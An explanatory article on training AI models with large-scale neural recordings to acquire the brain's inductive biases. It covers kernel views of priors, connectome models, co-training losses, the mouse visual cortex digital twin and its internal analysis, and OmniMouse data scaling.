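# Training AI models on large-scale neural recordings to give them the brain's inductive biases

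## What it means to learn a prior from brain activity

Artificial neural networks normally learn from images, sound or text, but some researchers also train them on recordings of brain activity. A neural network is a computer model with layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights) until the model does its task. A neural recording measures a brain's activity over time, for instance while a mouse looks at photographs or a person listens to a story. Researchers train the network to reproduce the recorded activity, hoping that it will also acquire the brain's ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. Early experiments used recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Later ones used recordings from monkeys and people, and the work spread from vision to speech and language.

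Success in learning a prior from brain activity can mean three things that are easy to confuse: the network predicts brain activity well, performs its own task more reliably, or computes the way a brain does. A network can predict brain activity well without performing its task more reliably, and it can do both without computing the way a brain does.

### Inductive bias

Many rules can fit any finite set of examples, so the examples alone never determine which rule produced them. A learner's inductive bias, or prior, is whatever makes it favour some of those rules over others that fit equally well. Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for the combined effect of everything that defines a learning algorithm, such as its architecture (the layout of units and connections) and its learning rule (the procedure that changes the weights).

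*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) illustrates the idea with a small simulation. A population of model neurons responds to a stimulus θ, such as the tilt of a striped pattern. A single downstream neuron, the readout, has to learn a target curve, which gives the correct output for every θ, from a few examples. In one version of the population each neuron's response changes smoothly with θ, and in the other it fluctuates rapidly. When the target is a slow wave, the readout from the smooth population gets it almost exactly right after 12 examples, while the readout from the fluctuating population is still wrong. With 120 examples both are perfect. When the target varies fast, the order reverses, and the readout from the smooth population fails at 12 examples. The readout can produce both curves from either population,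 and the populations differ only in how the readout fills in the curve between examples.

A prior is good or bad only for a given task. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* describes a trade-off in which algorithms with more built-in assumptions learn more easily but suit fewer problems.

The mathematics of the simulation also shows where the prior sits. Write rᵢ(θ) for the response of neuron i, and N for the number of neurons. The similarity of the population's responses to two stimuli is

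K(θ, θ′) = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ(θ) rᵢ(θ′),

and after training the readout's output for a new stimulus is f(θ) = Σ_μ α_μ K(θ_μ, θ), where the θ_μ are the training stimuli and the numbers α_μ depend on the correct answers to them. What the readout learned about one stimulus thus spreads to others in proportion to how alike the activity is. The individual neurons have dropped out of the formula, and only K remains. Bordelon and Pehlevan illustrated the point with recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of a mouse, the first cortical stage of vision. They mathematically rotated the whole population code, which scrambled every neuron's responses but left K unchanged, and the readout learned exactly as before. For a learner of this simple kind, then, copying a brain's prior does not require copying its neurons one by one. It is enough to copy which stimuli evoke similar activity.

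In the same recordings, the mouse V1 code made it easy to learn distinctions that change slowly with the angle of a grating and hard to learn ones that change quickly. It gave a simple readout little help in telling pictures of birds from pictures of mice. A prior taken from V1 reflects the kind of work V1 does, so it may not suit object recognition.

### Where a brain's priors come from

The usual argument for borrowing from brains is evolutionary. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, describes biological perception as the result of an enormous evolutionary search that selected biases for robust generalization in real environments. An animal inherits these biases through its genome, which is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so it must pass on something more compressed, such as rules for growing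 circuits.

Direct evidence for inborn priors comes from newborn animals. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024) exposed newly hatched chicks to an artificial companion of one colour and then tested how they responded to neighbouring colours. The chicks generalized more in one direction than the other, whereas an unbiased learner should generalize evenly in both. They also sometimes preferred colours they had never seen, and learned some colours faster than others. A model that starts with built-in preferences and updates them with experience fitted this behaviour. This is good evidence that evolved priors exist, though it concerns only one simple kind of learning about colour.

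"Direct Fit to Nature", a paper by Princeton researchers, argues instead that the brain is closer to a brute-force data processor, fitting its parameters to the very many examples it experiences, according to The Next Web (2020). If that is right, the brain has less evolved knowledge for a network to inherit, and a network with enough data of its own could do without it. Recordings might still help, since an animal's responses reflect much experience that the network's training set lacks.

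Activity in an adult brain can't be used to determine which of these views is correct, because it reflects both what the animal was born with and what it has learned since. This mixture hardly matters to an engineer who only wants a more robust network, but it matters a good deal to anyone who claims to have transferred the biases that evolution produced.

A second limit, which is harder to get around, is that recordings show the representation a brain has reached but not the learning rule that produced it. In the simulation above, the population code stayed fixed while only the readout learned, and the inductive bias came from the code and the learning rule together. A network that copies the code still changes its weights with its own training algorithm. If part of the brain's advantage comes from how its synapses (the contacts between neurons) change with experience, a recording of responses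 to pictures will not transfer that part to the network.

### Wiring or activity

Nobody knows in what form the brain stores its priors. *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations* mentions two candidates, stereotyped circuit layouts that arise in development and characteristic kinds of dynamic response. The first is a reason to study the brain's wiring, and the second is a reason to study its activity.

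To make a complete wiring diagram, called a connectome, researchers cut dead tissue into ultra-thin slices, image each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron through the stack by computer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that this has been done for the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, but that the largest dense reconstruction in mice is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for the human proofreading of a mouse connectome alone, though newer methods might bring the whole project down to about $100 million.

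Where a connectome exists, it can be surprisingly informative about neural activity. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 45,669 model neurons with the measured connections of the fly's motion-vision pathway. Only 734 parameters remained free, such as how fast each cell type reacts, and they set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any neural recordings. The trained models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and which cells detect motion. With random values for the free parameters, the network still predicted the light and dark preferences, but it predicted direction of motion poorly.

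The weakness of this approach is its free parameters. A connectome fixes which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how excitable each cell is, how strong one synapse is or how fast the connections change with learning (Liu, 2026, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*). Conclusions can depend on these values. In a model of the fly's centre for learning odours, Liu compared one set of real connections with a scrambled version. The real wiring was more accurate by 0.09 when the free values suited it, and it was also more accurate when each wiring had its own best values. It was less accurate by 0.09 when the values had to be compatible with physiological measurements. Liu takes the reversal as a sign that the model is inadequate, not that the fly's wiring is bad.

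Activity, by contrast, reflects all those unmeasured properties at once, since they all helped to produce it. But it covers only the recorded neurons and the stimuli shown, and many different circuits could have produced it. The two kinds of data work best together. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, simulated a "teacher" network and trained a "student" to match a small sample of its neurons. The student could infer the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance if it had the teacher's wiring, but not otherwise.

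That combination is mostly unavailable for mammals, which is the practical reason to use activity alone. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) argue that brain structure is not known in enough detail to transfer the brain's way of generalizing to a model. They therefore copy the brain's representation rather than its circuitry.

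### Recording methods

Four methods supply nearly all the data. The figures for the two single-neuron methods come from Schons, Zanichelli and colleagues and Mineault and colleagues.

| Method | What it measures | Resolution | Main weaknesses | Typical scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-photon calcium imaging | Light from a protein that glows when a neuron is active | Single neurons, often 1–30 samples per second | Slower than neurons fire; reaches only shallow tissue | Thousands of neurons at once, at the extreme about a million |
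| Electrodes | Electrical pulses (spikes) of nearby neurons | Single neurons, milliseconds | Damages tissue; hard to tell which neuron fired | Up to about 1,000 neurons; 3–4 hours per session with Neuropixels probes |
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow activity | Millimetres, seconds | Indirect and slow; each point averages over a great many neurons | Whole brain, often a few people for hours each |
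| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Milliseconds, but only centimetres | Mixes signals from different places | Tens to hundreds of sensors per person |

Invasive methods are largely confined to animals, so the human work relies on fMRI, EEG and similar measurements from outside the skull.

The datasets are small by machine learning standards. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) imaged about 8,000 neurons at a time in mice while showing them 5,100 different photographs for half a second each. Safarani and colleagues had electrode data from 458 V1 neurons, collected over 32 sessions with two macaques and 24,075 images. By comparison, CIFAR-100, a modest image classification dataset, has 50,000 labelled training images.

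The data are also noisy. A neuron responds differently each time the same picture appears, partly by chance and partly because the animal has moved its eyes or started to run. This puts a limit on any encoding model, that is, any model that predicts neural activity from the stimulus. The limit is the noise ceiling, the best score a perfect model could reach. To estimate it, experimenters show some images repeatedly: Li and colleagues showed 100 of theirs ten times each, and Safarani and colleagues showed 75 test images 40 to 50 times per session. Let σ² be the variance of a neuron's average response from image to image (the signal) and η² the average variance between repeats of one image (the noise). Even a perfect model can explain only the share

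σ² / (σ² + η²)

of the variance in single responses. If signal and noise are equally large, the ceiling is 50%, and a model that explains 40% has captured four fifths of what there was to explain. Many publications report this corrected figure, the fraction of explainable variance explained. Without the correction, a low score may mean a poor model or merely an unreliable neuron.

### Three ways to train on recordings

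One can fit a network to the recordings from scratch. The network usually has a large core, which turns the stimulus into features that all neurons share, and a small readout for each neuron, which combines those features into a predicted response. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex is the best-known example. Everything in such a model except its architecture and training algorithm comes from the brain data, so this approach needs a lot of recordings. The model also only predicts neural responses until someone attaches a task to its core.

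Co-training, or neural regularization, gives the network a task and the recordings at once. Training minimizes a combined loss, a number that is large when the network does badly:

L = L_task + αL_neural.

L_task measures errors on the task, such as wrong labels for pictures. L_neural measures how far the activity in one or more of the network's layers departs from the recorded activity. It can be the error in predicting each neuron's response or, as in Li and colleagues' work on mice, the difference between the brain and the network in how similarly they represent pairs of images. The factor α sets the weight of L_neural, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. The two terms can use different pictures, so a few thousand images with neural recordings can be combined with a much larger labelled set. Among networks that label the training pictures equally well, L_neural favours the one with the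 more brain-like representation, so it fits the definition of a prior. If L_task is a negative log-likelihood, minimizing L amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior proportional to exp(−αL_neural).

The remaining route is to take a model already trained on ordinary data and continue training it on brain responses. For speech and language models, this is known as brain-tuning. It suits fMRI, where recordings are scarce, because the model has already learned most of what it needs. But the model keeps the biases from its first training, and the new training can damage its existing abilities, so it is harder to attribute a change in performance to the brain data.

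The idea behind co-training goes back to Sinz and colleagues. They argued that artificial networks have rather unspecific biases and often learn patterns that hold only in their training data, and they proposed using neuroscience to constrain both representations and architecture. Safarani and colleagues credited them with the idea and named it the neural co-training hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network that learns a task and predicts neural responses from one shared representation will inherit useful biases from the brain and generalize better. In 2021 Safarani and colleagues still called it untested, but Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, count the 2019 mouse experiment among the first tests. The two papers may differ because that experiment matched similarities between images and did not train the classifier to predict individual responses. Fabian Sinz is an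 author of the proposal and of both experiments, so the early support came from closely connected groups.

### How to tell whether a network has inherited a prior

The most common test is generalization outside the training distribution. Researchers train on clean images and test on images with noise, blur, fog or compression (corruption robustness), or with tiny changes chosen to make the model err (adversarial robustness). An improvement shows that the network's bias has changed, but not that the change came from the brain, because many ordinary regularizers, including noise added during training, also make networks more robust.

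Learning from fewer examples is closer to what a prior means. In the simulation with two populations, the difference was clear at 12 examples and gone at 120. A network with a better prior should likewise have a clear lead when data are scarce, and that lead should shrink as data accumulate. An experiment that trains only on a full dataset could therefore miss a useful prior.

Errors also help show whether a network shares the brain's biases. Two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time but fail on quite different pictures. If training on brain data makes a network fail on the same pictures as people or monkeys, and confuse the same categories, that is better evidence of a shared bias than higher accuracy. These shared errors may be undesirable, since a faithful copy of the brain would include its weaknesses.

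This evidence means little without the right comparison, which is usually a shuffle control. Researchers repeat the training with the same neural responses but assign them to the wrong images. Shuffling keeps the overall statistics of the recordings and the extra burden on training, but removes the information about which image evoked which response. If the shuffled responses help as much as the real ones, the content of the recordings did not matter. This is a real possibility, because Jain and colleagues point out that in earlier work with V1 data, random noise with similar statistics produced comparable gains. A stricter comparison replaces the neural recordings with a good non-neural target, such as the features of another trained vision network, to test whether the brain offers anything that a second network could not.

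The controls also need fair tuning. Liu proves, for comparisons of wiring, that if the real wiring and a control are equally good on average, and a researcher keeps only the settings at which the real wiring succeeds, the real wiring will tend to come out ahead. By the same reasoning, a researcher who picks the α that works best with real recordings and reuses it for the shuffled ones biases the comparison toward the real recordings.

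## A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

A digital twin is an encoding model fitted to one animal's recorded neurons, and researchers can run experiments on the model by computer. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of mouse visual cortex by training a network on recordings pooled from eight mice, then adapting it to each new mouse using a recording of that mouse's neurons. The network only predicts how neurons respond to video. A model trained on pooled recordings and then adapted in this way is a brain foundation model.

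The recordings covered about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice. Each mouse could run on a treadmill with its head held still while natural videos played on a monitor 15 centimetres from its left eye. A two-photon microscope sampled the activity of excitatory neurons, the most common kind in the cortex, six or seven times a second. A camera followed the pupil and a sensor measured running speed so that the model could account for eye movements and arousal.

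### From video frame to predicted response

Each video frame passes through four modules. The first, the perspective module, estimates the image that reached the retina. Where a frame falls on the retina depends on where the eye is pointing, so a very small network converts the pupil's position into three angles of eye rotation. The module then treats the retina as part of a sphere and the monitor as a flat plane. It traces a ray from each point on the retina to the monitor and takes the brightness where they meet.

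The modulation module uses the mouse's running speed and pupil width (a sign of arousal) to represent the state of the mouse as a short list of numbers. The module is a recurrent network, so its output at each moment also depends on its own previous state. The core receives the same numbers at every point of the visual field.

The core holds most of the model's capacity and begins with a stack of convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter across an image and computes how well the filter matches at each position, producing a grid of values called a feature map. Wang and colleagues used 3D convolutions, whose filters span height, width and time, so a single filter can match an edge moving to the left. The filters use no future frames, since a neuron cannot respond to a frame that has not appeared yet.

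The feature maps then enter the recurrent part of the core, a convolutional LSTM ("long short-term memory"). It keeps a memory C for every position in the visual field and updates it at each time step t:

C_t = F_t ⊙ C_{t−1} + I_t ⊙ G_t.

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. F_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory is kept, while I_t sets how much of the new content G_t is added. All three depend on the current feature maps, the mouse's behavioural state and the previous output of the recurrent part. The core's response to a frame can therefore depend on much earlier frames.

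Wang and colleagues also tried a core with attention, a mechanism common in language models that lets each position draw on information from the others. The two versions were about equally accurate when trained on the full data, but the version without attention did better when trained on only four minutes of video. They suggest the simpler design may have a better inductive bias, though they may also have tuned the attention version too little. If the design is responsible, some of the model's prior comes from its architecture rather than from the mouse data.

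The core's output consists of 512 feature maps. To predict the response of neuron n, the readout module uses a position in the visual field, a list of 512 weights wₙ and a constant bₙ, all fitted to that neuron. If h is the list of the 512 feature values at that position, the predicted response is

rₙ = exp(h · wₙ + bₙ).

The exponential keeps the prediction positive. The model has to find the right position for each neuron, which is hard if it only ever samples one position. So during training, the readout draws positions from a bell-shaped distribution around its current estimate, and this distribution shrinks almost to a point by the end.

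Most of these parts contribute little individually. Accuracy fell by 2.3% without the perspective module, 2.8% without the modulation module, and 0.88% when 2D filters replaced the 3D ones. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the model's improvement over earlier ones to more training data. The later OmniMouse project examined this trend on a larger scale.

The published description of the model was incomplete. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that the model is an ensemble with four copies of the modulation, core and readout modules. Each copy has its own weights, and the final prediction is the average of their predictions. The correction also changes several smaller details but none of the results.

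### The training loss and the accuracy score

Wang and colleagues trained all four modules together to minimize the Poisson loss

Σ (r − y log r),

where r is the predicted response, y is the recorded one, and the sum runs over neurons and moments in time. If a neuron responds differently to repeats of the same video, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is its average response. A squared error would have the same minimum, but the Poisson loss treats errors differently. It comes from a model of spiking in which a neuron's variability grows with its activity, so an error of a given size counts for less when the neuron is very active. Predicting 1 when the response is 3 costs 1.30 more than a perfect prediction, whereas predicting 20 when the response is 22 costs only 0.10 more. The squared error is 4 in both cases. The choice made a considerable difference, as accuracy was 9.6% higher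 with the Poisson loss than with squared error.

To measure accuracy, they showed the mice some videos several times and kept these out of training. For each neuron they averaged the recorded responses over the repeats and computed the correlation between this average and the model's prediction, CC_abs. Because an average over a few noisy repeats is still noisy, they then divided by an estimate of the noise ceiling for this correlation:

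CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max.

With σ² and η² for the signal and noise variance, as before, and N for the number of repeats, CC_max estimates

√(σ² / (σ² + η²/N)).

If signal and noise are equally large and the experimenters show each video ten times, the best possible correlation is about 0.95.

A normalized correlation must be squared before it can be read as a fraction of variance, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a model that predicted half of every response would still score 1.

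Even without pooled data, the architecture was 25–46% more accurate on this measure than the previous best video model of mouse V1 when both were trained on the same three recordings. It also predicted neural activity in three higher visual areas about as well as in V1, although neurons in those areas respond to more complex features.

### Transfer to new mice and new stimuli

A recording session usually lasts about an hour, because the mouse loses attention and the equipment drifts. A model fitted to one session has to learn everything from that hour, including general properties of mouse vision that it could have learned from other mice. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one shared core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video, from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas of eight mice. They then froze the core's weights and fitted only new perspective, modulation and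 readout modules to each new mouse.

They tested this on four new mice, with seven amounts of training video between 4 and 76 minutes. For comparison, they trained individual models on the same recordings, using the same architecture but a core that learned from that mouse alone. They had chosen the architecture and training settings on a separate group of mice, so they did not tune the models to the test animals.

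The frozen core saved a lot of recording time. Models with it needed less than 30 minutes of video to pass a median CC_norm of 0.65 on new natural videos in every mouse, while the individual models needed more than 60 minutes. The saving was larger for drifting Gabor patterns, striped patches that fade out at the edges. The models with the frozen core reached 0.55 on these patterns after 16 minutes of natural video, while the individual models needed over an hour.

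Neither kind of model had trained on any Gabor patterns. The same was true of four other test stimuli:

- still photographs
- flashing dots
- directional pink noise, a blurry texture that drifts in one direction
- fields of moving dots, in some of which only half the dots moved together

The models with the frozen core predicted responses to all of these more accurately than the individual models did, and needed less data from the new mouse.

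The shared core helps most when data from the new animal are scarce, as a useful prior should. The individual models had the same architecture, so the advantage must come from what the core learned from the other mice. The comparison doesn't show whether only brain data could supply that advantage. A core trained to recognize objects in ordinary photographs might also transfer to new mice, and testing this would require freezing such a core and evaluating it under the same conditions. However, Wang and colleagues point to other research in which models trained on neural data are overtaking models trained on visual tasks.

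The model generalizes to new animals and new stimuli, but it only predicts neural activity. It does not classify what is in the video, so these results can't show whether the core would help a classifier cope with fog or noise. To find out, someone would have to attach a task to the core or use the model's predictions to train another network. Li and colleagues had already done something similar in 2019, when they used a predictive model to remove noise from mouse responses and then used the denoised responses to regularize an image classifier.

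The new animals were also similar to the old ones. Both groups were young adult mice with the same genetic modifications, recorded in the same laboratory while they passively watched a screen. Wang and colleagues name freely moving animals, more brain regions and more cell types as the next steps.

### Experiments on the twin

If the twin is accurate enough, a researcher can measure a neuron's preferences on the computer and use the time with the animal for something else. Wang and colleagues tested the twins' accuracy on about 30,000 neurons in three new mice. They trained the twins on natural video only, then showed the same test patterns to the mice and the twins.

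Each neuron's preferred orientation was measured using drifting noise at 16 angles. An index of orientation selectivity runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every orientation, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. For neurons whose index in the twin was above 0.5, the preferred orientation in the twin differed from that in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for random guesses. But only 11% of neurons were this selective. With a threshold of 0.3, which included 43% of neurons, the median difference rose to 7 degrees. For the minority of neurons that responded strongly to small flashing dots, the twins also located the preferred position in the visual field to within about 2 degrees.

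Passing these checks is harder than getting a good average score, because the model must predict a specific property of an individual neuron under stimuli it never trained on. The checks mainly support using the twin for strongly tuned neurons.

### Predicting anatomy in the MICrONS mouse

The same method helped connect neural activity with wiring. In the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse over 14 sessions. They then sliced the same tissue to make the cubic-millimetre wiring diagram mentioned earlier. After that, they could no longer show the mouse new videos, so further experiments on its neurons had to use a model.

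Sessions provided an average of only 42 minutes of training data. Individual models reached median scores of 0.48–0.65 on new natural videos, and the frozen core raised this range to 0.58–0.76.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether each neuron's readout contained information about its anatomy. They called the readout's 512 weights a functional barcode because the weights summarize which visual features drive the neuron. A simple classifier given only this barcode identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%). It also assigned neurons to 11 cell types, which anatomists had defined by shape, with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%). Both figures are averages over the categories, so a classifier could not score well by always naming the most common one.

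Depth could confound the cell-type result. The types lie at different depths in the cortex, and two-photon images become noisier with depth, so the barcodes might reflect image quality rather than properties of the neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore compared a classifier given only depth with one given both depth and the barcode, and found that adding the barcode significantly improved the fit. This rules out depth as the whole explanation, but it does not show how much of the 32% comes from depth.

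Some of the errors may also come from the labels. In *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to describe the branching of more than 30,000 excitatory neurons in the same tissue, and found that the shapes mostly form a continuum, with only a few distinct groups in the deeper layers. If so, some boundaries between the 11 types are arbitrary, and no classifier could reproduce them perfectly.

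The predictions about connections had a stronger control. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) examined 148 neurons with outgoing fibres (axons) that proofreaders had traced by hand, together with 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. It compared these partners with unconnected neurons whose branches passed within 5 micrometres of the same axons, and so had an opportunity to form a synapse but had not done so.

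To measure how similarly two neurons responded, Ding and colleagues ran 250 new ten-second videos through the twin and correlated the predicted responses. Connected neurons responded more alike than unconnected neighbours did. Because the readout stores a neuron's position separately from its feature weights, they could test the two separately. Neurons that respond to the same kind of pattern were more likely to be connected, even after accounting for how close their branches were. Overlap in the part of the visual field they cover did not improve the prediction at this scale.

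The twin was trained without anatomical data, so its success here is good evidence that the barcodes capture real properties of the neurons. This does not show that the twin contains a copy of the circuit, because the data on synapses came from the mouse and the twin only estimated what each neuron responds to.

Ding and colleagues also trained artificial recurrent networks on a simple classification task and found that units with similar responses became more strongly connected, as in the mouse. Disrupting those connections harmed performance more than disrupting random ones. This wiring rule may therefore be useful, but a network can apparently learn it from a task without brain data.

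### Inside the model

A model can accurately predict a neuron's output but compute it differently than the brain does. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) caution that foundation models' predictive success is not enough to show that they explain the brain. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested this for the mouse model by examining each stage of the network as if it were brain tissue.

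They showed the released model striped gratings and moving patterns of dots and lines, each drifting in eight directions, and sampled the activity of 2,000 units at every stage. They compared this activity with existing recordings from the retina and V1 of mice shown the same kinds of patterns.

Their two main tools are easiest to understand with a table of responses in which each row is a neuron and each column is a stimulus. A decoding manifold compares the columns. Each stimulus is a point, and two stimuli lie close together if they evoke similar activity across the whole population. If the points for different patterns form separate clusters, the activity can be used to tell which pattern was on the screen. An encoding manifold compares the rows. Each neuron is a point, and two neurons lie close together if they respond to the same stimuli with a similar time course. This shows whether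 the neurons fall into distinct types or vary gradually.

In the mouse, the decoding manifolds of both retina and V1 had clear clusters. In the model, the patterns were mixed together in the first convolutional layer and became most distinct in the recurrent part. A classifier used the three most similar examples to identify which of 11 patterns the model had received. Its accuracy was 41% from the first layer, 61% from the last convolutional layer and 73% from the recurrent part. Accuracy was lower from the readout (63%) and the final output (67%).

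Bertram and colleagues also averaged four standard measures of similarity between the model and the brain:

| Stage of the model | Similarity to retina | Similarity to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 0.26–0.33 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Recurrent part | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Final output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The recurrent part was the closest match to V1, as the researchers had expected. They had also expected the convolutional layers to resemble the retina, the first stage of the visual system, but the recurrent part was closer to the retina too.

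The encoding manifolds differed more from those of the mouse. Retinal neurons form distinct clusters that correspond to known cell types, while V1 neurons form a continuum. In the model's convolutional layers, a large group of units responded strongly to every pattern. The retina and V1 have no such separate group. In *Manifolds and Modules*, an earlier version of the study, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) traced these units to the edges of the feature maps. Filters near an edge extend beyond the image, so the network fills in the missing values, which produces artificial activity. When they sampled only from the centre of the maps, the group disappeared.

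The readout was the least biologically realistic part of the model. Its units formed many isolated clusters. Almost every cluster contained units from just one feature map, and the units within a map all responded in nearly the same way. Real neurons of a single type vary more, even in the retina. The model produces each neuron's response by adding up these specialized features in different proportions. The outputs form a continuum, as V1 neurons do, but too many respond briefly at the start of a stimulus and then stop.

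Bertram and colleagues also followed how the activity changed over time. In the mouse, activity evoked by the same pattern moves along similar paths, which form a bundle. The recurrent part of the model also had these bundles, but the convolutional layers did not, even though their filters cover up to 12 frames. The recurrent part's bundles were about as tight as those in V1, but had far fewer crossings between paths. Noise in the recordings could explain some of the crossings in the mouse, but Bertram and colleagues think it does not explain all of them, because noise should also have disturbed the paths earlier in the response. The measure is new and has no established baseline.

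They conclude that the model is only a partial digital twin. They propose making it more brain-like by adding recurrence to the early layers and forcing the readout to use fewer, more mixed features. The correction that Wang and colleagues published a few months later does not address these findings, but it may be relevant to one of them, because an ensemble of four separately fitted cores could produce more specialized feature maps than a single core.

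The training loss compared only the model's final output with recorded neurons, so the intermediate stages were not trained to resemble the retina or any other part of the brain. The model can still predict a neuron's response to a new video, but the mismatch is a serious problem for experiments that change something inside the model, such as removing a group of units to see what the same damage would do to a mouse.

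The decoding manifold is the more relevant of the two for transferring a prior, because Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that a simple learner's bias depends only on which stimuli evoke similar activity. The unnatural units in the readout are therefore less of a problem than they appear, provided that the similarities between stimuli are right. Representational similarity analysis, one of the four measures in the comparison, tests these similarities. Its correlation with mouse V1 was 0.46 for the recurrent part and 0.08 for the readout. The recurrent part is thus the better source for an engineer who wants to reuse the model's representation for another task, although its match to V1 is far from complete. Bertram and colleagues give no corresponding score between one mouse and another, so it is hard to judge how much closer a model could get.

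## How prediction improves with more recordings

The digital twin's shared core was trained on recordings from only eight mice. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) pooled recordings from 73 mice to find out how much such a model can improve with more data. The new dataset includes the recordings used to build the digital twin, and several of the same researchers worked on both projects.

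The dataset covers 323 sessions and more than 2.3 million neurons in the mouse visual cortex, sampled 6 to 14 times a second. The mice watched films, photographs and artificial patterns while sensors tracked their running speed, pupil size and eye position. The number of distinct neurons is smaller than 2.3 million, because the researchers often imaged the same mouse several times and closely spaced imaging planes can capture the same cell twice.

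### Neural tokens and masking

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. OmniMouse similarly divides neural activity into tokens, each describing a third of a second of one neuron's activity. The model takes in two seconds of a recording at a time, and a new token starts every sixth of a second, so each neuron yields 11 overlapping tokens. The model adds learned numbers to each token to identify its neuron, session and mouse. Willeke and colleagues report a dataset of more than 150 billion neural tokens, but in that figure a token is a single measurement. Each token inside the model spans roughly two to five measurements.

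Masking means hiding part of the data and training the model to fill it in. Each training step uses 4,096 neurons from one session, and the model has to predict the activity of 3,072 of them during the final second. For each hidden stretch of activity it receives the identity of the neuron and the time, and must work out the rest from whatever is still visible. The choice of mask therefore sets the task:

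- **Response prediction:** the video and the mouse's behaviour are visible, and all neural activity is hidden.
- **Forecasting:** earlier neural activity is visible, and the final second is hidden.
- **Population prediction:** some neurons are visible, and the model predicts the others at the same moment.
- **Behaviour decoding:** neural activity is visible, and the model predicts running speed, pupil size and eye position.

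Training draws at random from 119 masks, including mixtures such as forecasting with the video visible, so a single set of weights learns every task. In forecasting, a gap of a sixth of a second separates the visible activity from the hidden activity. Willeke and colleagues had filled in values between the slow measurements, so without the gap, information about the hidden activity could have leaked into the input.

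OmniMouse processes the video with a vision network that starts with random weights, so whatever it learns about visual scenes comes from predicting mouse neural activity and behaviour rather than from ordinary image datasets.

### More recordings or a larger model

To measure how the amount of data affects prediction, Willeke and colleagues trained models on 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions. Each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The smallest has one session from each of eight mice, and they tested every model on held-out parts of the recordings from seven of those mice. The larger sets also include more sessions from three of those seven mice. The remaining sessions were chosen at random.

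This design makes the scores comparable, but every model has trained on the mice it is tested on, so the experiment does not measure transfer to new animals. Some of the benefit of the larger sets may also come from having more recordings of the test mice.

The effect of data is easiest to see when the size of the model stays the same. These are the scores of the version with 5 million parameters, given as correlations between predicted and recorded values:

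| Task | 8 sessions | 323 sessions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Forecasting, with video | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Prediction from 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Prediction from 256 other neurons, with video | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Decoding eye position | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Decoding pupil size | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Decoding running speed | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

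Every score rose. Behaviour decoding had the largest absolute gain, from an average of 0.59 to 0.69, an increase of 17%. The two neural tasks with video had larger relative gains, of 28% and 30%.

The video also helped more when the model had trained on more recordings. Adding it to the activity of 256 neurons raised the score by only 0.02 for the model trained on 8 sessions, but by 0.07 for the model trained on 323 sessions. Much of what the second model learned from the extra recordings was therefore how neurons respond to what the mouse sees, which is the part that matters for giving AI models the brain's visual biases.

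The gains are still small for the amount of data. Using 40 times as many sessions improved forecasting with video by 0.07. If each doubling of the data kept adding the same amount, the next 0.07 would take about 13,000 sessions.

None of these scores can be compared with the digital twin's CC_norm values, because Willeke and colleagues score each prediction against a single noisy response and do not correct for the noise ceiling. For a model that predicts responses from the stimulus alone, the highest possible correlation with a single response is 0.71 if signal and noise variance are equal, but only 0.45 if the noise variance is four times the signal variance. A score of 0.33 would be less than half of the maximum in the first case and about three quarters in the second. The ceiling also differs between tasks, because activity from other neurons can help a model predict some of the fluctuations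 that it could not predict from the video alone.

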